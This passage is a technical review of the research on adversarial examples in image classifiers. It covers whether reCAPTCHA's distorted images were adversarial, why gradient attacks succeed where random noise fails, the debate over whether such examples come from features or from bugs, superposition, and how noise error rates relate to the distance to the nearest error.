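Hossen, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2*, came closest to carrying out Balaban's idea. Alongside their main work, they analysed the distorted pictures that reCAPTCHA had begun to show, which they suspected were adversarial examples.

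Hossen and colleagues first looked for distorted pictures among the 1,048 images they had collected. Software estimated the standard deviation of the noise at below 2 for 928 images and between 2 and 14.86 for the other 120. The 52 images above 10 looked extremely noisy and distorted. From these, they cut out the 172 grid cells that contained the object named in the challenge and sent every cell to four commercial image-recognition services, each of which returns a list of labels. They called a list an exact match if it named the object, acceptable if at least one label described something in the cell, and misclassified if no label related to the content.

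| Service | Exact match | Acceptable | No labels returned | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 31 | 68 | 32 | 41 (24%) |
| Microsoft Azure Computer Vision | 19 | 82 | 9 | 62 (36%) |
| Amazon Rekognition | 70 | 58 | 0 | 44 (26%) |
| Clarifai | 27 | 71 | 0 | 74 (43%) |

The services gave many of the misclassified cells a score above 90%, which Hossen and colleagues took as "a strong indication that those grids are adversarial". They reasoned that non-adversarial noise generally doesn't mislead a well-trained classifier and only lowers the score of the right class. But the services also classified some of the noisy cells correctly, so Hossen and colleagues hypothesised that reCAPTCHA was using adversarial perturbations on some images and random noise on others. They added that identifying adversarial perturbations was an open research problem.

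They assume the premise and never test it. They didn't have the clean originals, so nobody can say how many of the 172 cells the services would have misread anyway. The services may have misread some because a cell cut from a larger scene may hold only a strip of a car or half a hydrant. They also didn't add Gaussian noise of the same strength to clean cells to see how often the services then gave a wrong answer with a score above 90%, and they don't say how many such errors there were. If ordinary noise produced these errors on only 5% of cells, each service would still have returned eight or nine, and a reader might fairly call that "many" across four services.

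Their way of choosing images adds to the doubt. Selecting for a high noise estimate works well for finding random noise, but it would miss an attack like the one on the panda, whose changes are too small to see.

### What a vision service's score means

The 90% scores may not be softmax probabilities. AWS documents that its Rekognition service returns one or more labels for an image, each with its own confidence, along with broader parent labels, and by default omits labels scoring below 55%. Softmax outputs sum to one, so two labels above 55% can't both come from one softmax, and any default response with two labels must use another kind of score. Clarifai's *Prediction Parameters* describes a general model that returns the top 20 concepts by default, each with its own value. If Clarifai was very confident of both "nature" and "old" for Balaban's car, those scores can't both come from one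 softmax either.

When a service scores each label separately, a score of 0.95 for "art" reflects only how well that label fits and doesn't lower the score of any other. Softmax scores, by contrast, sum to 1, so a score of 0.95 for a wrong class leaves at most 0.05 for the right one.

The label "art" may also fit. Hossen and colleagues print the labels for one noisy picture of a fire hydrant, which covers three cells. For the middle cell, Clarifai returned "nature", "abstract", "pattern" and "art", Google returned "pattern" and "art", and Amazon's service recognised the hydrant. "Abstract" and "pattern" are hardly errors for a picture covered in coloured speckle, although they count as errors for someone looking for a hydrant. Clarifai also labelled one of the hydrant's cells "old" and two of them "nature", the same words that Balaban got for his car. Perhaps an attacker's perturbation pushed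 two different objects towards the same labels, but it seems at least as likely that Clarifai's model tended to use these words for degraded pictures in general. Testing one clean photograph of a car with Gaussian noise added would have helped to settle this.

Google's service also returned no labels for 32 cells, nearly as many as the 41 it misread. If it returns no labels when none scores high enough, then these pictures left it without a confident answer almost as often as they produced a wrong one.

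### What retraining recovered

Hossen and colleagues then tried the 52 images on their own object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name it. The detectors found 114 of the 203 target objects, or 56%, and gave the wrong name to just one. Nearly all their failures were therefore missed objects, even though they reported anything that scored above 0.2, a low threshold. The signature's supporters would expect this from noise, which they think lowers confidence. However, an attack aimed at whole-image classifiers might not carry over to detectors, and Hossen and colleagues suspect that Google aimed at classifiers.

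They next retrained the detectors on pictures with ordinary distortions: Gaussian noise, three kinds of blur, and changes in brightness and contrast. The detectors then found 149 objects. Further training on 500 distorted pictures from reCAPTCHA raised the total to 167, but also raised the number of wrongly named objects to 13.

The detectors improved after training on ordinary distortions, which is hard to reconcile with a strong attack on them. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments, training on random noise did almost nothing against adversarial examples. A maxout network got 89.4% of them wrong after normal training, 86.2% after training with coin-toss noise and 90.4% after training with uniform noise, and it was about as confident in its errors each time. If Google had computed its perturbations against something like these detectors, training on Gaussian noise and blur shouldn't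 have enabled them to find 35 of the 89 objects they had missed.

The comparison is inexact because perturbations made for another model are weaker than direct attacks, the blur and contrast changes may have helped more than the noise did, and some of the 89 objects were perhaps just hard to see. Hossen and colleagues suggest that reCAPTCHA draws its perturbations from a simple distribution, since so few examples were enough to learn it. Their results are what we would expect if most of the distortion was ordinary noise and blur. They neither rule out an adversarial part nor show that any of the 172 cells had one.

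Later work on CAPTCHA pictures weakly supports the same conclusion. *Evaluating Google’s reCAPTCHA v2 Security Through Single-Category Object Detection* (2026), a Princeton thesis, describes a detector trained only to find cars and tested on 1,132 reCAPTCHA pictures. When it reported a car, it was right 96.8% of the time, but it found only 57.0% of the cars. The thesis concludes that Google's techniques mainly suppress detections and seldom cause misclassifications. However, this is weak evidence about confident errors, because a detector trained only on cars cannot label a car as something else.

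In *Seeing Through the Mask*, Jabary, Kuzhagaliyev and colleagues (2024) found visible patterns of circles, squares and diamonds laid over the pictures in hCaptcha, a competing service. They also report imperceptible perturbations, but don't describe how they distinguished these from noise. They rebuilt the visible patterns and tested them on ImageNet photographs that all their models had classified correctly. Circles at 50% opacity lowered a ConvNeXt's accuracy by 62 percentage points and its average probability for the true class by 66. That probability falls whether or not the wrong answer is confident, so these figures don't show how confident the wrong answers were. They do show that a CAPTCHA designer can fool many models at once with a fixed pattern, which is neither random noise nor the output of a gradient attack. Jabary and colleagues point out that imperceptible perturbations tend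 to work only on the model they were made for. A company that didn't know which models solvers would use therefore had a reason to prefer visible distortion.

### Image CAPTCHAs in 2026

Websites still use picture grids but depend on them less. Telegraph India's *Websites no longer trust visitors* describes systems that look mainly at signals such as mouse movements, typing speed and device details, and show a puzzle only to visitors who seem suspicious. Google is testing a check in which visitors make hand gestures in front of a webcam. Google Cloud's *Hand gesture verification* explains that the software extracts the coordinates of 21 points on the hand. According to Android Authority's *Google wants you to prove you're human* (2026), people who can't do the gestures get the old picture and sound challenges instead.

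It is less clear how well CAPTCHA pictures still stop software. In *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, Schneier (2026) discusses a transcript in which a Claude model took so long to choose the odd shape out that the challenge expired. The model is so strong that Anthropic restricts access to it. He compares this with unofficial reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed all 48 levels of a game made of CAPTCHAs.

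## The view that an attack finds a direction that random noise misses

Another view is that an attack differs from noise in its direction. A classifier's logits change a lot when the pixels move in certain directions, but hardly at all in most others. The gradient gives an attacker one of these sensitive directions, whereas random noise almost never points along one. On this view, high confidence in the wrong class is a by-product of continuing to move the image in that direction after the predicted class has changed. If this is right, a weak attack should cause low-confidence errors, and very strong noise should cause some high-confidence ones.

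### How small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues made the argument with a linear model, for which the arithmetic is exact. Suppose a classifier has two classes, and each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The gap between the two logits is then

$$g(x) = w \cdot x + b = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$$

where $w$ is the difference between the two classes' weights. The classifier chooses the first class if the gap is positive and the second if it is negative, with a confidence of $1/(1+e^{-|g|})$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the gap by $w \cdot \delta$, whatever the image.

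If the first class is the true one, the fast gradient sign method lowers every pixel value that has a positive weight by $\varepsilon$ and raises every value that has a negative weight by $\varepsilon$. All $n$ changes reduce the gap, so their effects add up. The effects of coin-toss noise mostly cancel:

$$\text{attack: } w\cdot\delta = -\varepsilon\,\|w\|_1 \qquad\qquad \text{noise: } w\cdot\delta \approx \pm\,\varepsilon\,\|w\|_2$$

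Here $\|w\|_1$ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The noise figure is the standard deviation of the shift, which averages zero.

For a numerical example, take the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, an $\varepsilon$ of 8/255, and weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The average absolute weight is about 0.08, so the L1 norm is about 245, while the L2 norm is about 5.5. The attack shifts the gap by 7.7, and noise typically shifts it by 0.17. For an image with a gap of 4, the results are:

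| Perturbation | Gap | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | right | 98% |
| Coin-toss noise, $\varepsilon$ = 8/255 | typically 3.8 to 4.2 | right | 98% |
| Sign attack, $\varepsilon$ = 8/255 | −3.7 | wrong | 98% |
| Sign attack, $\varepsilon$ = 5/255 | −0.8 | wrong | 69% |
| Coin-toss noise, 23 times as strong | typically 0 to 8 | wrong on 16% of draws | 81% on average when wrong |

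The first three rows match the confidence signature, but the last two don't. The weaker attack moves the image in the same direction as the stronger one, but the classifier makes its error with low confidence because the image ends just past the decision boundary. Many of the errors under strong noise are made with high confidence, even though the noise has no special direction, because some random draws carry the image far past the boundary. Before clipping, that noise would change every value by 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a person would struggle to recognise the picture.

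In this model, noise of any strength also causes errors less often than a successful attack. The gaps after adding noise are spread symmetrically around 4, so more than half of the draws leave the answer right, while the attack at 8/255 makes it wrong every time.

The shift equals the L2 norm of the weights times the L2 norm of the perturbation times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. At 8/255, the attack and the noise both have an L2 norm of 1.74, so their shifts differ only because of the angle. The cosine is 0.80 for the attack and typically 0.018 or -0.018 for the noise.

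If the weights are normally distributed, the attack's advantage over noise is $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$, which is 44 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 310 for an ImageNet picture. The advantage depends on the classifier using many pixels. If it used only one, the L1 and L2 norms of its weights would be equal, and noise would shift the gap as far as the attack does, in the harmful direction half the time.

The argument also holds in practice for trained weights, which aren't independent random draws. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean images to 99% under a sign attack with $\varepsilon = 0.25$. They argue that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. Their one-step attack relies on the loss being roughly linear around the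 image, so its success on deep networks supports this explanation.

### How much larger random noise must be

Deep networks have curved decision boundaries, and Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out how curved a boundary can be before the argument fails. They start from $r^*$, the smallest perturbation in L2 norm that changes a classifier's answer for an image with $d$ values. They then restrict the search to a random subspace, meaning all combinations of $m$ randomly chosen directions, and call the smallest successful perturbation there $r^*_S$. When $m = d$, the search is unrestricted and is an ordinary attack. When $m = 1$, the perturbation can only move along one random line, which is their model of random noise. They call the cases in between semi-random noise, where the subspace is random but an attacker picks the worst perturbation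 inside it.

For a linear classifier, they proved that with high probability

$$\|r^*_S\|_2 \approx \sqrt{d/m}\;\|r^*\|_2$$

The square root appears because a fixed direction keeps only about $\sqrt{m/d}$ of its length when projected onto a random $m$-dimensional subspace. A perturbation confined to that subspace must therefore be about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long to close the logit gap. Random noise moves along a single line, so $m = 1$ and the factor is $\sqrt{d}$, about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet. In the linear example above, the nearest point on the boundary is 0.72 away in L2 norm, while the distance along a random line is typically around 40.

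The full theorem gives upper and lower bounds with two constants that don't depend on $d$. In the plotted setting, both constants lie between 0.8 and 1.3 once $m$ reaches 250. The bounds are much looser for a single random line, because it may run almost parallel to the boundary and meet it only very far away.

Curved boundaries obey nearly the same rule if they are flat enough. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by fitting balls against the boundary. At each point they find the largest ball that touches the boundary there without crossing it, do the same on the other side, and keep the smaller radius. The curvature $\kappa$ is one divided by the smallest such radius anywhere on the boundary, so it is zero for a flat one. The condition is

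$$\kappa\,\|r\|_2 \le \frac{0.2}{\zeta}\cdot\frac{m}{d}$$

where $\|r\|_2$ is the image's distance from the boundary between its class and another, and $\zeta$ is one of the two constants, which is at least 1. The condition applies separately to each pair of classes that are close enough to matter, so the sharp corners where three classes meet don't break it.

This condition is hard to meet for pure noise. Noise moves the image $\sqrt{d}$ times as far as the attack does, nearly all of it parallel to the boundary. Over that distance, even a slight curve in the boundary can make the noise cross it much sooner or never. On ImageNet with $m = 1$, the condition requires a radius of curvature at least 750,000 times the image's distance from the boundary.

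Fawzi and colleagues tested the rule on four networks: LeNet on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, and VGG-F and VGG-19 on ImageNet. For 1,000 images per network, they divided the measured ratio of $\|r^*_S\|_2$ to $\|r^*\|_2$ by the predicted $\sqrt{d/m}$. The averages were between 1.00 and 1.10 for every subspace they tried, from a quarter of the dimensions down to a hundredth. The agreement is close, but a hundredth of the dimensions on ImageNet is still about 1,500, while a random line has only one. They checked curvature only by plotting two-dimensional slices of the boundaries. The curvature in one set of slices was low enough to satisfy the condition with $m$ at a thousandth of $d$. Their evidence is therefore stronger for semi-random noise than for pure noise.

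The semi-random case also shows that the line between noise and attack isn't sharp. An attacker who controls only 1% of the dimensions, chosen at random, needs a perturbation just 10 times the minimum, which may still be invisible. Fawzi and colleagues added many shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" to a picture, in the proportions that fooled a network with the least change. The result looked the same as the original, but the network classified it as a pineapple. The designer of a CAPTCHA could likewise generate random textures and mix them in the proportions that best fooled a classifier.

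The perturbations $r^*$ and $r^*_S$ both end on the boundary, where the top two classes tie, so the theorem covers when the classifier gives a wrong answer, but not how confident it is in that answer.

### Searching for adversarial examples at random

The rule implies that someone could test a network with a lot of heavy noise and never notice adversarial examples right next to the test images. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, tried this. They attacked each image with a gradient method and recorded the L2 norm of the smallest successful perturbation they found. They then gave each vulnerable image 2,000 random perturbations of up to 2, 5 or 10 times that norm, and counted the image as fooled if even one of the 2,000 changed the answer:

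| Test images | Values per image | Vulnerable to the attack | Of those, fooled by noise up to 2 times as large | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 2,700 | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |
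| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.1% | not tested | not tested | 1.4% |

The first three rows give medians over two-class networks, while the ImageNet networks had 1,000 classes. The error rate for a single draw of noise must be far lower than these figures, because each image had 2,000 chances to be misclassified.

The best of 2,000 random directions typically has a cosine of about $3.4/\sqrt{n}$ with the sensitive direction. If the boundary were flat, noise should therefore fool half of the vulnerable images once it is about $\sqrt{n}/3.4$ times as large as the smallest attack. This ratio is 8 for Fashion MNIST, 15 for traffic signs, 16 for CIFAR-10 and 114 for ImageNet. The observed rates roughly follow this order, but noise succeeded at somewhat smaller sizes than predicted. For example, noise 5 times as large as the attack fooled 13.4% of Fashion MNIST images, when a flat boundary predicts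 almost none. Either the real boundaries bend towards some images, or the attack found perturbations that were larger than necessary, which would make the noise larger too.

Sutton and colleagues call this combination of vulnerability and resistance to noise a paradox of apparent stability, and explain it with high-dimensional geometry. In their 2023 preprint, they draw images from two overlapping balls of radius 1 and separate them with a flat boundary halfway between the centres. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any slice through its centre, so nearly every point is about as far from the boundary as the centre of its ball is. With 150,528 dimensions, centres 0.1 apart and points spread uniformly over the balls, a perturbation of length 0.1 can push almost any point across the boundary. But by their bound, a random perturbation of length up to 2.5 causes an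 error less than once in 4 million tries.

The data in this example don't look much like photographs. The bound holds only if the points are spread almost evenly over the ball, whereas Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, found that real image classes are concentrated in small regions of pixel space, and more so at higher resolution. But the published paper also shows, without any assumption about the data, that for any single image near a locally flat boundary, the chance that random noise of a given size pushes it across the boundary falls exponentially with the number of dimensions. This result does require the image to be some distance from the boundary. Sutton and colleagues constructed a case in which that distance shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows, and random noise keeps a fixed chance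 of causing an error.

Error rates under random noise can still help estimate the distance to a flat boundary, but not its direction. Training on noise has the same weakness. Goodfellow and colleagues' maxout networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of attacked digits after such training. Their explanation is that the average dot product between the noise and any fixed vector is zero. Many noisy training images are therefore no harder than clean ones, and some are easier, so the network learns little about the direction an attacker would use. The noise had the same $\varepsilon$ as the attack, so it remained unclear whether stronger noise would have helped. Sutton and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with much larger noise, which greatly reduced accuracy on clean images without making the networks much less vulnerable to attack.

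### Whether the direction contains real information

None of this explains why training gives a network such sensitive directions in the first place. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the directions carry real information about the classes. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after an attacker has applied the worst permitted perturbation:

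$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta} \; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A feature that passes the first test and fails the second is useful but non-robust. A faint texture that is more common in photographs of dogs than of cats could be such a feature, if an invisible change to the pixels can add or remove it. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor features that people can see.

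Their main experiment tests whether a perturbation contains such features:

1. Take a training photograph, say of a cat, and choose another class as the target.
2. Perturb the photograph slightly until an ordinary network assigns it to the target class. It still looks like a cat.
3. Label it with the target class.
4. Train a new network on a whole dataset of these images, and test it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

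People would say that the new training set is mislabelled throughout. If the perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first network, the second could learn nothing from them that applied to clean photographs. Ilyas and colleagues got these accuracies:

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet (fewer, broader classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
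| Perturbed, target class fixed by the true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The most surprising result is in the last row, where all the photographs of one class carried the same wrong label. A network trained on them still classified 43.7% of clean CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. If it had relied on the visible content of its training photographs, it would have learned to mislabel clean ones in the same way.

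These results suggest why networks misclassify adversarial examples with high confidence. The perturbation may add features that predict the target class in photographs, whereas random noise does not. The results also suggest why attacks transfer between networks, since two networks trained on similar photographs would learn similar features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the perturbed images. The designs that learned most from them were also the ones that the first network's adversarial examples fooled most often.

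Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, raised a doubt about the random-target version. The attack may add faint traces of robust features, which Goh calculated could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. The fixed-target version is harder to explain this way, because there the much stronger visible features all point to the wrong label.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. Nakkiran attacked one CIFAR-10 network while requiring ten others, trained from different random starting weights, to keep classifying the image correctly. The attack still worked on its target 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% of the images fooled a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for ordinary projected gradient descent. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-target experiment with these images, the new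 network learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels. It classified only 2.5% of clean photographs correctly, compared with 23.7% when the training images came from ordinary attacks.

Nakkiran also built a task with nothing subtle to learn, in which a network classifies pictures as all-black or all-white after a little noise has been added to the pixels. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran gave 10% of the training pictures the wrong label. A network was robust after a single pass through this data, but when it was trained until it fitted nearly all the labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to change its answer on almost every test picture. Overfitting can therefore create a sensitive direction that is unrelated to the classes.

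Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They added that Nakkiran's examples strengthen the link between features and transfer, since these examples do not transfer between models and a model trained on them does not learn to classify ordinary images. The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. It is still an empirical question whether an ordinary attack produces examples that come from useful features or examples like Nakkiran's.

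Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured this. They trained four further copies of a CIFAR-10 network from different starting weights and checked how far each successful adversarial example moved the copies' average output. They compared this with the usual difference between genuine images of the two classes. An example that barely moves the copies exploits a quirk of one network, which they call an adversarial bug. Taking "barely" to mean less than a tenth of the usual difference, the share of bugs among successful attacks was:

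| $\varepsilon$ | Share of bugs |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

At the usual strength of 8/255, ordinary attacks on an ordinary network almost always change features that other networks also use, while very weak attacks mostly exploit bugs.

The two kinds also respond differently to further random changes. Crawford and colleagues flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured images from a stronger attack at 16/255. Examples from ordinary projected gradient descent kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, while those built with Nakkiran's method went back to the true label 85.7% of the time. A test that looks for attacks by randomly changing the image and checking whether the label changes would therefore work on bugs like Nakkiran's but miss most examples from ordinary projected gradient descent.

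*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the idea of non-robust features from everyday photographs to medical scans and notes that these features look like noise when isolated from the image. That would explain why the perturbation in the panda picture looks like static even though GoogLeNet's response to it was not random.

### Interference between stored features

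A more recent explanation concerns how networks store features. A layer with 500 dimensions has room for only 500 directions at right angles to each other, but a network can represent many more features than that if it lets their directions overlap a little. Researchers call this superposition. Overlap causes interference. If feature $i$ has direction $v_i$ and strength $a_i$, then reading off feature $j$ gives

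$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

The sum is usually small, because few features are active in any one image and their effects partly cancel. As with the pixels, an attacker can choose changes whose effects all add up. If 100 features each overlap the target feature by 0.05, changing each by 0.1 with the right sign shifts the target by 0.5, while random signs typically shift it by 0.05.

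In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) first tested the idea on small linear networks that had to represent more classes than they had dimensions. They derived the best direction for an attack from the overlaps between classes. The attacks they ran had an average cosine of 0.92 to 0.97 with that direction, compared with 0.00 for random directions. This close match was expected, since in a linear network the derived direction is the gradient of the logit gap. They learned more from a network with as many dimensions as classes. It stored each class at right angles to the others, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded without changing the true class.

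Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches, and narrowed the layer just before the output. They tested whether the overlaps predicted how much an attack would also raise or lower the logits of the classes it wasn't aimed at. The correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for CIFAR-10's ten classes, and 0.16 when it had ten. However, the network with two dimensions was only 58.7% accurate, compared with 89.3% for the one with ten, so the explanation worked best on a classifier too inaccurate to be useful. Stronger weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, had a similar effect without narrowing the layer. It made the network use fewer dimensions and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't the only possible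 cause.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and argue that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. In toy networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, they increased superposition by making the features rarer, and vulnerability generally rose with it. Training the same kind of network on adversarial examples reduced superposition. They also suggest that a new network can learn from the perturbations in the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues because the perturbations combine many features that are useful individually but interfere with one another.

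Gorton and Lewis's evidence from a real network is less direct, because nobody can yet adjust superposition in a trained ResNet18. They instead used sparse autoencoders, which try to break a network's activity down into separate features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of more robust networks more accurately, which suggests that those networks have less superposition. Projected gradient descent also raised the average number of active features in the last stage of the network from 126 to 351, as we would expect if it makes many features interfere. But the one-step sign attack raised the number only to 128. Gorton and Lewis also didn't test random noise of the same size, so any unfamiliar perturbation might cause some of the increase.

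Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a geometric explanation for confident errors on adversarial examples. For each class, they consider the set of all inputs that a network assigns to it with more than 90% confidence. In a standard CIFAR-10 network, this set varies substantially in about 3,060 of the 3,072 input dimensions, whereas real photographs of a class vary in about 10 by the same measure. A set that extends in almost every direction should pass close to every image, so an attacker would need only a small change to produce a confident wrong answer. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust, as the explanation predicts.

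However, part of the 3,060 may come from the method used to find members of the set. It starts from uniformly random images, which vary in all 3,072 dimensions, and follows the gradient until confidence passes 90%. If the images move only a short distance, they will end up almost as spread out as they started. The high dimension would then result from random images being close to a confident answer, and would not explain why they are close.

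Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues studied the role of dimension by shrinking the same photographs to several sizes. Across a range of network designs, attacks needed less distortion on larger images, which fits the linear argument. The researchers leave open whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks causes this.

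## The view that noise errors and adversarial errors are the same errors

A third view compares where noise and attacks move an image in pixel space, rather than the directions they move it in. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that both move the image into the same region of misclassified inputs. Random noise occasionally lands there, while an attack searches for the region's nearest point. If they are right, we can roughly estimate how close a network's adversarial examples are from its error rate in noise.

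### The error set

Ford and colleagues define the error set $E$ as all the inputs that a classifier gets wrong. They assume that the perturbation doesn't change the true class, so a panda with noise added is still a panda. Two familiar measures of robustness then describe the same set:

$$\text{corruption robustness} = \Pr[\,x_{\text{noisy}} \notin E\,] \qquad\qquad \text{adversarial robustness} = \Pr[\,d(x_{\text{clean}}, E) > \varepsilon\,]$$

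Robustness to noise is the chance that a noisy image falls outside $E$, the set of images the classifier gets wrong. It depends on how much of the noise distribution $E takes up, which is a kind of volume. Adversarial robustness is the chance that a clean image lies more than $\varepsilon$ from the nearest point of $E$. In general, neither measure determines the other, because $E$ can be large but far from clean images, or tiny but close to them. To calculate one from the other, we need to know the shape of $E$.

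### From an error rate to a distance

The simplest shape is a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of a flat boundary. A two-class linear classifier has an error set like this. Suppose the boundary is at distance $d$ from a clean image. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each pixel value also has standard deviation $\sigma$ along any single direction, including the one that leads straight to the boundary. The rest of the noise runs parallel to the boundary and makes no difference. The noisy image is therefore misclassified when that one component exceeds $d$, which gives the error rate $\mu$:

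$$\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma) \qquad\text{and so}\qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the distribution function of the standard normal. Its inverse is negative for any error rate below one half, so the distance is positive.

In Ford and colleagues' example, a linear model has a 1% error rate in noise with $\sigma = 0.1$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is −2.33, the nearest error is 0.23 away. That distance doesn't depend on the number of dimensions $n$, but the noise moves the image by about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. This is 0.17 in three dimensions and 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, so the noise moves the image more than 20 times as far as the nearest error. The geometry is the same as in Fawzi and colleagues' square-root rule, but this calculation starts from a measurable error rate.

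The distance grows very slowly as the error rate falls:

| Error rate in noise with $\sigma$ = 0.1 | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| one in a million | 0.48 |
| one in 10¹⁵ | 0.79 |

Ford and colleagues calculate that for the nearest error to be more than a distance of 5 away, the error rate would have to be below one in 10¹⁵, even in very heavy noise with $\sigma = 0.6$. That rate is too low to confirm by sampling.

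*Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) extends the calculation for linear models from two classes to many and, in high dimensions, from Gaussian noise to most kinds of noise that are independent across pixel values.

### How closely trained networks fit

Ford and colleagues checked the formula on five deep networks. Three classified CIFAR-10 images, one after ordinary training, one after training on noisy images and one after training on attacked images (adversarial training). The other two classified ImageNet images, one trained with noise and one without. For each test image, the researchers found the $\sigma$ at which noise caused errors 1% of the time, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error.

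Most of the results lay close to the line for a linear model. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors farther away than the formula predicts. Each plotted point is a median over 50 images, so the good fit applies to typical images and hides exceptions. The search also stopped at a distance of 1, and an attack can fail to find a closer error.

Ford and colleagues also drew two-dimensional slices of pixel space, each through a clean image, an error found with noise and an error found with an attack. In the two slices they feature, the attack's error and the noise error belong to one connected region with a nearly straight edge:

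| Clean image | $\sigma$ | Typical distance of a noisy image | Share of noisy images put in the wrong class | Predicted distance to an error | Distance of the attack's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 picture | 0.04 | 2.22 | 0.21% ("frog") | 0.081 | 0.159 |
| ImageNet panda | 0.08 | 31.4 | 0.1% ("miniature poodle") | 0.246 | 0.189 |

Both predictions are within a factor of two, although the noisy images are 14 and 166 times as far away as the attack's errors. The CIFAR-10 row probably contains a misprint, because an error rate of 0.21% gives a predicted distance of 0.115, while 0.081 corresponds to a rate of 2.1%. The prediction is within a factor of two either way.

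The panda is also a counterexample. When Ford and colleagues allowed the attack to target any wrong class, they found an "indri" error only 0.024 away, a tenth of the distance predicted from the poodle errors. With a flat boundary that close, the classifier would label 38% of the noisy pandas as indris. Unless it does, the boundary there must be sharply curved, and the formula fails for the error an attacker would use.

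The most persuasive slice is in the appendix. For another CIFAR-10 picture, noise with $\sigma = 0.05$ caused errors about 1.7% of the time. At that rate the formula gives a distance of 0.106, and the attack found an error at 0.12. Ford and colleagues then averaged many of the noisy images that the network had misclassified, which cancels what differs between draws and keeps what they have in common. Each noisy image was about 2.8 from the clean one, but their average was only 0.33 away, and the network still misclassified it. The noise errors evidently shared a direction, and averaging them recovered a small harmful perturbation without using a gradient. This was only one picture, though, and in another slice the noise error and the attack's error belong to different wrong classes.

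### The Gaussian isoperimetric bound

For clean images, the half-space formula is an approximation. For noisy images, Ford and colleagues have a theorem that holds for any classifier. Among all sets that Gaussian noise hits with probability $\mu$, a half-space has the fewest noisy images near it. This is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, and it puts a lower limit on the chance that a noisy image $x$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of the error set:

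$$\Pr[\,d(x,E) \le \varepsilon\,] \;\ge\; \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \varepsilon/\sigma\big)$$

The right-hand side reaches one half when $\varepsilon = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. The median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is therefore at most this value, which is the same distance the half-space formula gives. If a classifier gets 1% of noisy images wrong at $\sigma = 0.1$, at least half of all noisy images lie within 0.23 of an error, however curved the classifier's boundaries are.

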